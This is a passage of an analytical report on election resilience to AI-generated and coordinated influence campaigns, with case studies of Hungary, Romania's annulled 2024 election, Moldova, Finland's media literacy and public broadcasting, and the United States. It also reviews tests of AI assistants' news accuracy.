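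The quality of the fakes also limits what we can learn from Hungary. Political Capital calls the execution video fully realistic, while EDMO's brief describes it as quite clearly recognisable as AI, which is why Lakmusz decided not to fact-check it. The images could have looked real even though few viewers mistook such a staged story for news footage. The video could still have done harm, because vivid pictures can affect people who know they are artificial. But the campaign contained few fakes like the pension video, which made an opponent appear to say something believable. Hungary is therefore weak evidence of what a hundred such videos would do, especially if they appeared in the last two days before a vote.

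Most importantly, the campaign broadcast the same videos to everyone, whereas the chatbots in the Polish experiment answered each person's own arguments with facts. Fidesz showed frightening images to people who had heard the message for years. Its defeat is evidence about floods of synthetic content, but almost none about persuasive chatbots or covertly steered assistants. None of these studies checked whether the hundreds of pro-government outlets affected what chatbots told Hungarians about the election.

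### The institutions that held

The public broadcaster and the media regulator had lost their independence long before anyone made an AI video, so AI did not cause their failure. The broadcaster became another outlet for the campaign.

Orbán conceded defeat, and Tisza took office in May. The election authority therefore passed its most important test, but the test was easy because Tisza's 19.5-point lead left little to dispute. The authority might have struggled if the election had been decided by a few thousand votes and a fake recording had appeared beforehand.

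The courts only partly protected voters. A court ruled that Fidesz's claims about Tisza's plans for pensions, taxes and military service were false. Pro-government media also circulated an AI-written "Tisza programme" whose promises included an extra tax on pets, and a tabloid version went to every household despite a court ruling. Even an independent court that rules correctly can fail to protect voters if the side it rules against ignores the ruling during the campaign.

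Independent journalism lost owners, money and access but kept enough readers to have influence. Reporters published leaked conversations between Hungarian and Russian leaders, and Tisza used them to argue that Orbán was the real threat to Hungary's sovereignty. Magyar reached people directly through livestreams and comment sections. Fidesz had captured most of the traditional media, but it had not closed the internet or banned its opponents. A government that had done both might have stayed in power.

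### Rebuilding public media

Tisza submitted a media bill on 12 June, and parliament passed it 11 days later. According to *Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026), the law ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the heads of public media, and replaced the old broadcasting structure with two companies, one for radio and television and one for the national news agency. A new Independent Public Media Board oversees the companies' independence and finances. The governing party, the opposition and professional media organisations each nominate three board members, so the government's nominees cannot form a majority alone.

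Press freedom groups mostly approved of the law's contents but worried about how quickly it passed. The International Press Institute's *Hungary* (2026) calls the law an important first step but says parliament rushed it through without public consultation. It also calls for further reforms on state advertising, ownership transparency and media concentration, which the change of broadcaster doesn't address. Serdült (2026), in *Papíron jól néz ki az új közmédia*, found that the bill followed European practice in many respects, but warned that political appointees could abuse some of its rules to undermine newsrooms. CPJ's *Hungary's initial media reforms are promising but lasting safeguards still needed* (2026) reports that the government also abolished the Sovereignty Protection Office at the end of June.

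On 21 November the new board chose Attila Kert to run public radio and television. Budapest Business Journal's *Attila Kert Elected to Lead Hungary’s Public Broadcaster* (2026) reports that 14 eligible candidates presented their plans and that Kert, who had led the Hungarian bureau of the news channel Euronews since 2013, won six votes to one. He has promised to restore the broadcaster's credibility and investigate Russian influence on it, according to Euronews (2026).

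An open competition is clearly better than appointment by the ruling party, but the law protecting the board is not much stronger than the one it replaced. Tisza has eight more seats than it needs for a two-thirds majority, so it could rewrite the rules again without any opposition votes, as Fidesz did in 2010.

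## Romania and Moldova: courts and election authorities under an influence campaign

On 6 December 2024, the nine judges of Romania's Constitutional Court unanimously annulled the whole presidential election over an online campaign for one candidate. The runoff was less than two days away, and some votes had already been cast. Hungary's election authority never had to decide whether a tainted result could stand, because the winner's lead was so large. In neighbouring Moldova, the police and election commission acted before the September 2025 parliamentary vote, and the commission removed two parties from the race.

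### The first round and the intelligence files

Călin Georgescu, a far-right independent, came first on 24 November 2024 with 22.94% of the vote. Elena Lasconi of the liberal Save Romania Union also reached the runoff with 19.18%, 2,740 votes ahead of the prime minister, Marcel Ciolacu. Polls had put Georgescu below 1% at the start of the month and at 10.6% three days before the vote, according to the Romanian Intelligence Service's *Note No. 1 to the Romanian Supreme Council for National Defense* (2024).

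The European Court of Human Rights' *Călin Georgescu against Romania* (2025) describes what followed. The Constitutional Court ordered a recount, then validated the result on 2 December. Two days later President Klaus Iohannis declassified notes from the intelligence services and the interior ministry. The Constitutional Court then reopened the matter on its own initiative and annulled the election.

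The notes describe two campaigns on TikTok. In one, supporters coordinated on a Telegram channel, where they got instructions on which hashtags and emojis to use and how to alter videos so that TikTok would treat them as original. Georgescu had declared a campaign budget of zero, but in the month before the vote Bogdan Peșchir, a Romanian programmer, paid $381,000 to TikTok users who promoted the candidate.

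The Romanian Ministry of Internal Affairs' *Information Note* describes a campaign in which more than 100 influencers accepted money to talk about an ideal president without naming anyone. Commenters then filled in Georgescu's name. Most of the influencers didn't know whom they were promoting, and about half had cut their ties with the videos by the time the ministry wrote its note.

The authorities have never agreed on how many fake accounts there were or when they became active. The prosecutor general's figures below are from Marica's *Case involving ex-presidential candidate Călin Georgescu*.

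| Authority | What it reported on TikTok | When the surge began |
|---|---|---|
| Romanian Intelligence Service, 2024 | 25,000 accounts tied to the campaign | Two weeks before the vote |
| Interior ministry, 2024 | About 130 accounts with influencer videos; no artificial amplification found before the vote | After 25 November, when the vote was over |
| Prosecutor general, 2025 | Some 20,000 automated accounts and over two million comments | One day before the vote |

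Accounts that became active the day before the election can hardly explain Georgescu's rise in the polls, which started weeks earlier. Many of his promoters were also real people. TikTok told the authorities that 1,183 accounts had used one of his hashtags in all their videos, and said most belonged to people who posted voluntarily. Only 76 existed purely to promote him.

### How much of it was AI

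The files contain almost no evidence of generative AI. The two notes on the TikTok campaign don't mention it. The Foreign Intelligence Service's *Analysis of national security risks* (2024) mentions it only in a general account of Russian methods and never names Georgescu. The Constitutional Court nevertheless cited the non-transparent use of "digital technologies and artificial intelligence" among its reasons, without giving an example. The judges may have meant TikTok's recommendation algorithm, which isn't generative AI.

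In September 2025 the prosecutor general, Alex Florența, spoke of an "inflation" of AI-made messages, according to Romania Insider's *Romania’s cancelled 2024 presidential elections influenced by Russia, general prosecutor says* (2025). But he was mostly describing what was happening at the time, so his remark is weak evidence about November 2024. Romania is best treated as a case of paid promotion and coordinated accounts. AI would now make both cheaper, and a later campaign might not need the people Peșchir paid.

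### Was the court right to annul?

The Constitutional Court of Romania set out its grounds for annulment in *Hotărârea nr.32 din 6 decembrie 2024* (2024). The constitution requires the court to ensure that presidential elections follow the proper procedure, and the judges wrote that this duty must not be read narrowly. They found that unlabelled advertising and the abuse of algorithms had misinformed voters, that one candidate's exposure had come at the expense of the others, and that his declared budget of zero contradicted the intelligence notes. The English summary in Dobrescu's *Annulment of the electoral process* (2025) refers to "vote rigging", which is misleading because nobody found that the votes had been miscounted.

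The argument for annulment needs four premises:

1. Someone manipulated the campaign in breach of the law.
2. The manipulation was large enough that it may have changed the outcome.
3. No lesser remedy would have been enough.
4. The court had the authority to decide this, and decided it fairly.

The Venice Commission's *Urgent Report on the Cancellation of Election Results by Constitutional Courts* (2025) provides the best yardstick. The commission, a body of constitutional lawyers that advises the Council of Europe, set out general standards and declined to judge the Romanian facts. The Romanian rights group APADOR-CH drew its own conclusion from those standards when it announced that *the 2024 cancellation of the Romanian presidential elections violated several democratic standards*.

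The claim of manipulation holds only where money is concerned. A campaign of that size cost money, and TikTok confirmed Peșchir's payments. Prosecutors later accused him of buying votes.

Russia's role is much less certain. Spotmedia's *Analysis of declassified reports* points out that only one of the five declassified reports gives Russia a significant part. A critic in Brussels Signal's *Zero evidence* (2025) finds no suggestion of foreign funding at all. That is hard to reconcile with the Romanian Intelligence Service's account that a South African company offered influencers €1,000 for a video. The influencer campaign looked Russian to the interior ministry because it resembled one in Ukraine. But in December 2024 the investigative site Snoop reported that tax inspectors had traced the payment for it to the National Liberal Party, which had its own presidential candidate. The party denied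 paying to promote Georgescu.

After the 2025 rerun, VSquare, a Central European investigative outlet, wrote that nobody had yet been able to prove Russian influence. That September, Florența said investigators had identified four companies with clear links to Russia that had targeted Romanians during the campaign. This supports the claim that Russia interfered, but it doesn't show that Russia directed or paid for Georgescu's rise.

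The Venice Commission considers it too demanding to require proof that irregularities changed an election result. It is enough that they may have changed it, but a court that acts on its own initiative has to explain why it thinks so. The commission lists Romania among the countries whose own law seems to require more, that an effect be more likely than not.

The Romanian judges did not estimate the campaign's effect, but a rough estimate is possible. Georgescu would have missed the runoff if about 350,000 of his voters, one in six, had stayed at home, or fewer if they had switched to his rivals. It seems plausible that the campaign won him that many votes, since hardly anyone had heard of him a month earlier and the chatbot experiments suggest that people are easier to sway when they know little about the choice. The contest for second place was so close that almost any large campaign could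 have changed who faced him in the runoff.

However, many voters did want a nationalist candidate. Georgescu and George Simion, another nationalist, together won about 37% of the vote in November 2024. When Simion ran without Georgescu in May 2025, he won 41% in the first round. TikTok may have put Georgescu ahead of Simion, but it didn't create the nationalist electorate in two weeks.

Romania's election bureau had tried a lesser remedy on 20 November, when it ordered the removal of Georgescu's unlabelled campaign material. TikTok received the request the next morning and took almost 30 hours to confirm that it had blocked the posts in Romania. The Romanian Intelligence Service later found that the content was still available there on election day.

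After the vote, the main alternative to annulment was to publish the files, prosecute the financing offences and let the runoff go ahead. Voters would have known about the allegations and could have rejected Georgescu themselves. Defenders of the annulment reply that he would have been in the runoff only because he cheated, and that a court would find it far harder to remove a sitting president. *Romania’s Electoral Crisis* (2024), from the American foreign policy institute FPRI, calls Romania's response a blueprint for defending democracy, but it describes the foreign interference as "confirmed" when it had not been. Under the Venice standards, annulment is a last resort and must do less harm than accepting the flawed result. Romania's annulment cancelled every vote, including those for candidates who had followed the rules.

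The ruling is weakest on authority and procedure. Verfassungsblog's *The Second Round that Wasn't* (2024), a legal commentary published the day after it, calls the ruling "extreme and deeply concerning" and stresses that the same judges had declined to annul the same vote four days earlier. The deadline for complaints had also passed, according to the Polish institute PISM (2024). Romania's election law has detailed rules for annulling a presidential election at a candidate's request, but the judges didn't mention them.

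In partial answer, the court's defenders can point out that a duty to ensure proper procedure would mean little if judges had to ignore evidence that arrived late. The Venice Commission accepts that new evidence can justify reopening a validated result, but it insists that the candidates affected must be able to respond and that a court must not rely solely on classified intelligence. Nothing in the ruling suggests that the judges heard Georgescu. The notes were public by then, but the evidence behind them was not, so nobody outside the services could check it.

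Georgescu could not get another court to review the annulment. The European Court of Human Rights rejected his complaint without deciding whether the annulment was justified, because the European Convention's right to free elections applies only to elections for legislatures, and Romania's president isn't part of one.

### The rerun and its aftermath

The authorities barred Georgescu from the rerun. Nicușor Dan, the pro-European mayor of Bucharest, beat Simion in the runoff on 18 May 2025 with 53.6% of the vote. Simion conceded, then asked the Constitutional Court to annul the election, citing foreign interference. The court refused. It had already received an annulment request after the first round, which included complaints about dead people on the electoral rolls (Constitutional Court of Romania, 2025). Once a court has annulled one election, losing candidates have a reason to ask it to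 annul others.

Romania Insider wrote that the annulment "gravely impacted" trust in the democratic process, but it cited no survey. Any fall in trust would be hard to attribute to the ruling, because Romanians already had little trust in their institutions. Turnout was still about 53% in both first rounds and rose to about 65% in the 2025 runoff, so people hadn't given up on voting. The government obeyed the court, and the new president took office.

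The dispute over the ruling has not ended, though:

- In July 2026 prosecutors opened a criminal investigation into the annulment itself after 600 complaints, as Marin (2026), in *Parchetul General confirmă că a deschis un dosar penal*, reports.
- In November Simion's party, AUR, published more than 400 pages accusing the court, the secret services and the European Commission, according to Rachieru (2026), in *Ce cuprinde raportul AUR despre anularea alegerilor prezidențiale din 2024*.
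- On the second anniversary a former president of the court, Augustin Zegrean, called the annulment a black stain on its history in an interview with Novacovici and Hera (2026), in *Anularea alegerilor rămâne o pată neagră în istoria Curții Constituționale*.

The state's explanation for the annulment has also shifted. In September 2025 President Dan said Russia had substantially influenced the 2024 election. In November 2026 he said the reason for the annulment was undeclared campaign spending, not Russian influence (Popescu, 2026, *Nicușor Dan*). The two statements are compatible, and the second is closer to the ruling, which never mentions Russia. But many Romanians had heard for two years that the court saved the country from Moscow. Dan still hasn't published the full report he promised about 18 months ago. The court's current president, Simina Tănăsescu, says the decision alerted the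 world to the risks of digital technologies and AI (Ilie, 2026, *Președinta CCR vorbește despre anularea alegerilor din 2024*).

A criminal trial is unlikely to settle who was behind the TikTok campaign. In August 2026 the High Court allowed the trial of Georgescu and 21 others to begin (Dumitrescu 2026, *Romania's High Court clears trial of far-right ex-candidate Georgescu*). They are accused of acting against the constitutional order, and they could be convicted of that without the trial showing who ran the campaign.

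The court could still get its rulings obeyed, but it lost the acceptance of a large part of the electorate. By the standard set at the start, that is a partial failure, even if the judges prevented something worse.

### Moldova acts before the vote

Moldova had more warning than Romania. During its 2024 presidential election and referendum on joining the European Union, police accused a network run by the fugitive businessman Ilan Shor of paying about 130,000 people for their votes. The authorities therefore expected vote-buying again in the September 2025 parliamentary election, when President Maia Sandu's pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS) was defending its majority.

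Police had carried out about 2,000 searches by the middle of the campaign, according to EDMO's *Republic of Moldova before elections* (2025). The resulting criminal cases involved electoral corruption, including paid protests. Researchers and journalists also published their findings early enough to be useful. A month before the vote, DFRLab's *Cross-platform campaign accuses Moldova’s Sandu of meddling in Romanian elections* (2025) exposed a network of fake and apparently hijacked accounts on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok that attacked PAS. As its title suggests, the campaign used Romania's troubled election as propaganda material in Moldova.

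AI played a clearer part in Moldova than in Romania, though a supporting one. A BBC reporter who joined a paid network undercover found that its organisers taught recruits to write posts with ChatGPT, but warned them that too much AI would make the posts look unnatural. Police and reporters could infiltrate the network because it still needed people to run the accounts, and they would have fewer ways to infiltrate a fully automated one.

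The amount of content a campaign produces is a poor indicator of its influence. EDMO's *Republic of Moldova two days before the elections* (2025) describes one anti-European campaign that reached just over 27,000 people a month, about 1% of Moldovans.

The election commission took the most drastic step on 26 September, two days before the vote, when it excluded Heart of Moldova, a member of the main pro-Russian bloc. It did so after a court restricted the party's activities at the justice ministry's request. The rest of the bloc stayed on the ballot. The commission also excluded Moldova Mare, a smaller party, over illegal financing. PAS won 50.2% of the vote and 55 of the 101 seats, and the bloc came second with 24%.

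### What made the difference

Moldovans' existing views may have limited the campaign's effect whatever the police did. They have argued for decades about whether to align with Russia or Europe, and most had already taken a side. PAS had won 52.8% in the previous parliamentary election, in 2021, so its result hardly changed. Romanians were judging a man they had only just heard of, so the different outcomes don't establish that Moldova's defences worked and Romania's didn't.

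The two countries also differed in preparation and timing, which are easier to connect to what their institutions did. Moldova's police were looking for a network they already knew, while Romania's services described theirs only after the first round, although TikTok had first reported promotion of Georgescu in 2020 and found it suspicious in 2021. Foreign support probably helped Moldova too, since the European Union had kept a civilian mission there since 2023 to help the country withstand such operations. But a lack of outside help doesn't explain Romania's late response, because it had access to plenty of expertise as an EU member. With two countries and at least four differences, nobody can say how much each difference contributed.

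Whatever the explanation, a court that acts before polling day has the advantage of not having to estimate how many votes a campaign changed, which the Romanian judges couldn't do, or cancel votes already cast. The Venice Commission also wants disputes about candidates and campaigning settled before voting begins, where possible.

The drawback is that authorities have to act on weaker evidence, against parties that may be innocent, and often to the government's benefit. Moldova's justice ministry, part of a PAS government, moved against a rival party. A party excluded on a Friday can't get a meaningful appeal before a Sunday vote. PAS might well have kept its majority anyway, but it had only four seats to spare, so opponents can claim that the exclusions decided the election. A government that controls its country's courts could use the same powers to decide which opposition parties may run.

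The safest early measures therefore regulate money and labelling rather than who may stand. Four days before the vote, Romania's election bureau rightly ordered the removal of unlabelled advertising, but unlike Brazil's electoral court, it lacked the power to make TikTok comply quickly. If TikTok had complied in time, Georgescu would still have been on the ballot, with the same supporters but less hidden promotion, and the judges might never have had to decide whether to annul the election.

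## Finland: trusted public broadcasting and media education

Courts and election authorities usually act once a campaign is under way, as they did in Romania and Moldova. Finland is better known for preparing its public in advance, by teaching children from kindergarten to judge what they read and by paying for a broadcaster that most people trust. CMPF's *Finland 2026* (2026) reports that the country places fifth in international rankings for press freedom and first in those for trust in the media and media literacy. Journalists often credit the schools. ThePrint's *Finland has found the most effective method to counter fake news* cites the media literacy ranking as evidence, but that ranking doesn't measure what schools teach about the media.

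### What the Media Literacy Index measures

The ranking comes from Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026), the latest edition of an index that the Bulgarian institute has published since 2017. It combines eight existing statistics for 41 European countries. Press freedom makes up 40% of the score and education 45%, mostly through the reading results of 15-year-olds in PISA, the OECD's international school test. Trust in other people counts for 10% and online political participation for 5%. The index does not test whether people can recognise a false story, and the institute writes that it measures "if not media literacy itself, then predictors of media literacy".

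Finland came first in every edition of the index until 2026, when Denmark overtook it by a fraction of a point. An expanded version adds six countries outside Europe, including the United States. Multiplying each country's published scores by their weights gives the number of points each component contributes.

| | Finland | United States | Romania |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom | 29.2 | 20.0 | 16.4 |
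| Education | 29.4 | 29.3 | 15.6 |
| Trust in other people | 8.9 | 5.6 | 2.9 |
| Online participation | 3.3 | 3.6 | 1.9 |
| **Total, rounded** | **71** | **59** | **37** |

Education contributes almost nothing to Finland's lead over the United States. American pupils read slightly better (504 points in PISA, compared with 490), but Finland makes up the difference in science, mathematics and university enrolment. About three quarters of its lead comes from press freedom and the rest from trust. Education accounts for much more of Finland's lead over Romania, but good schools can produce strong readers without lessons about the media.

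Finland could therefore abolish media education and keep its score for years. Some of the data are also old. Half of the press freedom component comes from Freedom House, an American organisation that last published its press freedom scores in 2017.

Using the index as evidence that media education works is also circular. The institute includes education in the index partly because Finland's government regards its schools as a main defence against information warfare. Finland then scores well, and journalists cite the score as proof that the schools are working. By the same logic, Finland's fall from 74 points in 2023 to 71 in 2026 would mean its media lessons had got worse, which nobody has shown either.

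The institute compares its scores with two sets of survey results and finds that in high-scoring countries, fewer people avoid the news and more tend to see Russia's invasion of Ukraine as a threat to their own country. Neither result measures whether people believe fewer falsehoods, and there are other possible explanations for both: a free press could explain why fewer people avoid the news, and foreign policy could explain how they see the invasion.

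### What Finland does

Finland's national curriculum includes "multiliteracy", the ability to interpret and produce text, images, sound and video, in every subject instead of making media literacy a separate one. The guidelines for early childhood education also include multiliteracy. A mathematics teacher can show how statistics mislead, and an art teacher how cropping changes what a photograph seems to show. Faktabaari, a Finnish fact-checking organisation founded in 2014, also produces teaching materials based on fact-checkers' methods. The government treats media literacy as part of "total defence", the principle that the whole of society should prepare for a crisis or war.

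The public broadcaster, Yle, has a legal duty to serve everyone on equal terms and to support democracy with a wide range of information and opinion. It carries no advertising. A special tax that rises with income up to a fixed limit has funded it since 2013. Parliament elects Yle's supervisory council, so politicians have some formal power over the broadcaster, although CMPF judges that Finland has solid safeguards for the media's political independence.

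Those safeguards came under strain in 2016, when Prime Minister Juha Sipilä sent a Yle journalist angry emails about reporting on a possible conflict of interest. Yle's managers then restricted further coverage, and several journalists resigned in protest. The law hadn't stopped the managers from giving way, but the journalists made the dispute public. The press council, an outside body run by the Finnish media, later reprimanded Yle, the country's largest newsroom. In Hungary, Fidesz had removed or weakened most such checks.

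More recent disputes have been about competition and funding. Commercial publishers complained that Yle's free articles made it harder for them to sell subscriptions, and since 2022 the law has required most of Yle's online text to accompany video or audio. In 2024 the parties in parliament agreed to freeze Yle's funding for three years, and it has since cut jobs.

### Is it the teaching?

Finland has a free press, high trust, relatively little inequality, a language few foreigners speak and long experience of Russian pressure. Any of these could protect it as much as its schools do. Denmark, Ireland and the Netherlands have nearly the same index score without a Russian border or Finland's curriculum. High trust isn't essential for a good score either, since Estonia ranks sixth although only 34% of Estonians say most people can be trusted, compared with 68% of Finns.

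The effect of media education is especially hard to separate from the effect of living next to Russia, because the Russian threat is one reason Finland teaches it. Proto Thema traces the current programme to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014. But Finns were used to Soviet and Russian propaganda long before that, and people who expect a neighbour to lie may dismiss its claims without being taught to. That suspicion wouldn't necessarily help against a Finnish party's chatbot or an American company's assistant.

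Finland's small language protects it less from propaganda now that AI systems write fluent Finnish. Equality could help by leaving fewer people poorly educated and cut off from the news. Its effect should last longer than the language barrier because it doesn't depend on how the propaganda is made.

Finns score above average on direct tests, though by less than the rankings suggest. In an online test that the OECD published in 2024, adults in 21 countries judged whether short news items were true. Finns did best, getting about two thirds right, compared with an average of 60%. Most of the Finnish adults had left school before the current curriculum began in 2016, so that curriculum can't explain much of their lead. Finnish eighth-graders also scored above average in ICILS, an international computer-based test that partly covers judging whether online information is reliable, but their results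 fell between 2018 and 2023.

A convincing test would compare similar pupils who had and hadn't received the lessons. That is difficult in Finland because the curriculum applies to the whole country, so there is no obvious comparison group. Randomized trials in other countries are better evidence of what media education can do. Finland has both nationwide media education and high trust, but this doesn't establish that the teaching produced the trust.

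### Does public broadcasting make people better informed?

The evidence for public broadcasting, the other half of Finland's defence, is better. In a 2009 study, James Curran and colleagues compared news coverage and public knowledge in Finland, Denmark, Britain and the United States. Finns and Danes correctly answered between 62% and 67% of the questions on serious news, compared with 59% for Britons and 40% for Americans. The gap in knowledge between advantaged and disadvantaged people was also smaller in the countries with strong public television. But the four countries differ in many ways besides television, and Curran and colleagues concluded that wider social conditions mattered more than how the media were organised.

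Soroka, Andrew and colleagues (2012), in *Auntie Knows Best?*, used online surveys from 2010 to compare people within each of six countries, not including Finland. Each survey had 10 to 16 questions about current affairs, sport and entertainment. Respondents had to identify Angela Merkel and the Taliban, for example. People who are interested in politics are more likely to watch public news, so the researchers used propensity score matching. They estimated how likely each person was to watch public television news at least five days a week, based on age, education, political interest and use of other media. They then compared frequent viewers with less frequent viewers who had a similar estimated likelihood.

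The table gives the estimated effect on overall knowledge in standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would move a person from the middle of the population to ahead of about 68% of it. "Unclear" means the true effect could easily be zero.

| | Frequent viewers of public news | Frequent viewers of commercial news |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | +0.47 | +0.12 (unclear) |
| Japan | +0.46 | +0.24 |
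| Britain | +0.31 | −0.30 |
| Canada | +0.22 | +0.07 (unclear) |
| South Korea | +0.02 (unclear) | +0.06 (unclear) |
| Italy | −0.11 (unclear) | +0.14 (unclear) |

Public broadcasting is not enough on its own. Its advantage over commercial news in informing people was largest where the broadcaster had strong legal independence from government, got most of its money from the public and attracted a large audience. The pattern was clearest for legal independence, which was strongest in Norway and Britain and weakest in Italy. South Korea's main public channel drew about a quarter of viewers but relied heavily on commercial income, and it made no measurable difference to what people knew.

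Soroka and colleagues warn that six countries are too few to confirm these patterns statistically. The pattern for independence rests on only five, because they had no score for South Korea. The scores also measure only formal independence, which would have been misleading in Hungary.

Matching only accounts for differences that the survey recorded, so it can't fully correct for who chooses to watch. Two frequent viewers with the same education and stated interest in politics may still have known different amounts before they started watching. In Britain, watching the news on ITV, a commercial channel, is unlikely to make people know much less, so at least part of the −0.30 probably reflects who watches ITV. The BBC's +0.31 may contain a similar error in the other direction.

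Studies that follow the same people over time handle this better, and their results are mixed. One in Norway, the country with the largest effect in the table, found no evidence that public news was more informative than commercial news. Another found benefits in Denmark and the Netherlands, but only in some circumstances. A comparison of 35 countries found an effect only among people who knew little to begin with. If that is right, public broadcasting matters most for voters who are hard to reach in other ways.

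Self-selection can also affect comparisons between countries. An informed public may demand a good broadcaster and vote to keep paying for it, as the Swiss did in March 2026. Yle could therefore be good partly because Finns are well informed, which would make its effect on them look larger than it is.

An independent, well-funded broadcaster probably raises people's knowledge moderately, by less than the largest figures in the table. That knowledge could offer some protection against falsehoods and against chatbots that argue with many facts, but nobody has compared how much chatbots persuade viewers of public and commercial news.

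### When people ask an assistant instead

Voters can't use Yle to check a chatbot's claims if they also learn what Yle reported from a chatbot.

People have begun to get news from AI assistants even where public broadcasters are strong. *One in five Britons now using AI to access news* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a survey by the regulator Ofcom in which the BBC still dominated. One in five is far more than the 4% of Britons who told the Reuters Institute that they use chatbots for news each week, presumably because Ofcom asked about a wider range of uses. Many of these people never reach the original article. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

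*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the EBU and BBC, is the largest test of how AI assistants handle public broadcasters' news. The EBU is an alliance of public broadcasters, and 22 of them, from 18 countries, took part. In May and June 2025, they asked the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions in 14 languages. DW reports that journalists then rated 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them.

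They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers. These problems most often involved sourcing (31% of answers), followed by accuracy (20%) and missing context (14%). Google's Gemini raised the average considerably. It had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly with sources, compared with about a third for the other three assistants combined. Assistants did worst on complicated or fast-changing stories, such as the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake.

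Yle tested the assistants in both Finnish and Swedish. In one Finnish answer about whether Viktor Orbán is a dictator, ChatGPT wrongly cited an article by Yle's EU specialist as discussing how Orbán had weakened the courts. A reader who trusts Yle would have had good reason to believe the answer. The share of flawed answers ranged from 26% to 67% across the broadcasters, but the study wasn't designed to compare countries. Each set contained only about 120 answers, and some journalists may have marked more strictly than others.

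The 45% figure is not the chance of being misinformed, because it includes true statements with a bad link. The journalists also work for organisations that compete with assistants for audiences, so they may have judged the answers harshly. Each question asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Few ordinary users would do this, and it gave the assistant more opportunities to misquote the broadcaster.

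Assistants had also been improving. In the BBC's part of the test, the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. Some of the drop may be due to easier questions, because the second round had fewer about breaking news.

The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to repeat the test regularly. But in July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the 2025 figures, which are for models the companies have since replaced.

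A newer American test is more encouraging. NPR, the public radio network, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, turned false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia into 30 questions. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled, and *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that every chatbot identified the false premise. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) reports that the six chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and did better than four search engines. The AI summaries above search results did worse, which matters because people see them without choosing to ask an AI.

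The two tests measure different things, so an assistant can reject a well-known Russian lie and still misquote Yle on the budget. Rejecting such lies protects voters against foreign propaganda that fact-checkers already know about, but voters also need accurate answers about ordinary domestic politics, where fewer people will notice a mistake.

Media education may not help much with those mistakes. Pupils learn to check the source, but journalists in the EBU and BBC study said it could take several hours to check a single answer properly, and few voters will do that. It might be more practical to teach pupils to open the original article before relying on an answer about anything important.

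### Does high trust carry over to AI?

People used to reliable institutions might assume that AI systems are reliable too, which would turn Finland's greatest strength into a weakness. The evidence so far doesn't support such a simple link. In the election experiments, average trust in AI was lower in the Canadian sample than in the American one, although Canadians trust their government far more than Americans do. The experiments had only three samples, all from online panels, so they don't rule out the link. Reuters Institute's *Generative AI and News Report 2026* (2026) is a better basis for comparing Nordic trust in AI with trust elsewhere because it covers nine countries, including Denmark, Finland and Norway.

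Distrust of the news doesn't reliably make people wary of AI. Few Britons trust the news, but in BBC research just over a third of British adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trusted AI to summarise information accurately. In the Reuters Institute's survey, however, only 6% of Britons trusted news from AI, so answers depend heavily on what people think the question is about.

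People may instead trust an assistant's answer because of the names it cites. *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026) describes a survey in which people's trust in AI answers depended on the news organisations behind them. That trust is sometimes misplaced, because 15% of the answers that referred to a participating broadcaster misrepresented its reporting with significant inaccuracies. A wrong answer citing Yle would probably be more convincing in Finland than one citing a distrusted broadcaster would be elsewhere.

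Yle could also lose trust because of mistakes in AI summaries of its reporting, even though it didn't make those mistakes and can't correct them. In the BBC's research, 42% of adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

Public broadcasters want more control over how AI assistants use their work, but withholding it could make the assistants' answers worse. Relatively few newsrooms publish original reporting in Finnish, and the national news agency has been cutting staff. If Yle withdrew its articles, assistants would rely more on foreign or less careful sources. The 2022 restriction on Yle's online text may already have reduced the Finnish reporting available to assistants, since lawmakers were considering competition with newspapers rather than the sources available to chatbots.

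## The United States: polarized voters and weak public broadcasting

The United States lacks most of what protects Finland. Humprecht and colleagues' index put the country in a group of its own because it combined a huge market for false stories with small public broadcasters, scattered audiences and low trust in news. But the index leaves out much of what matters in a disputed election, including the local offices that count votes, the courts, and the federal agencies that used to track foreign influence. The midterm elections of 3 November 2026 showed how some of these institutions cope with AI. Two weeks before the vote, Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated a false accusation against a Senate candidate. Researchers traced the accusation to Russia.

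### Local elections and the federal offices behind them

No national authority runs American elections. States write most of the rules, and roughly 10,000 counties, cities and towns handle most voter registration and ballot counting. This makes a national election hard to rig, but a fake about one county can cast doubt on a whole state's results. In October 2024, a staged video seemed to show someone tearing up ballots for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. The county's election board declared it fake within hours, and three federal agencies attributed it to Russia the next day.

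Most of the federal offices that did such work have since closed or shrunk. In February 2025 the attorney general disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, paused its election security work and stopped funding the centre through which election offices shared warnings. The State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation in April, and in August the director of national intelligence announced plans to dismantle the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which coordinated the intelligence agencies' work on foreign influence. The administration argued that such offices had pushed social media companies to suppress Americans' lawful opinions. Without federal help, a county clerk who recognises a fake ballot in a video can't find out who in Russia made the video.

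The courts have held up better than public trust in elections. Trump and his allies lost nearly all of their more than 60 lawsuits over the 2020 election, some before judges he had appointed, and Joe Biden took office. Yet about two thirds of Republicans told pollsters that Biden hadn't won legitimately. Some local officials shared their doubts. In 2022 the commissioners of Otero County, New Mexico, refused to certify a primary because they distrusted the voting machines, and certified it only after the state's supreme court ordered them to.

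### Partisan news and the end of federal funding

Hallin and Mancini described the American press in 2004 as commercial and mostly neutral, but partisan outlets now have large audiences. In 2023 Fox News paid $787.5 million to settle a lawsuit over its broadcasts of false claims that a company's voting machines had rigged the 2020 election. Internal messages showed that some hosts and executives had doubted the claims and worried about losing viewers to rival channels. Defamation law made the network pay heavily, but more than two years after the election.

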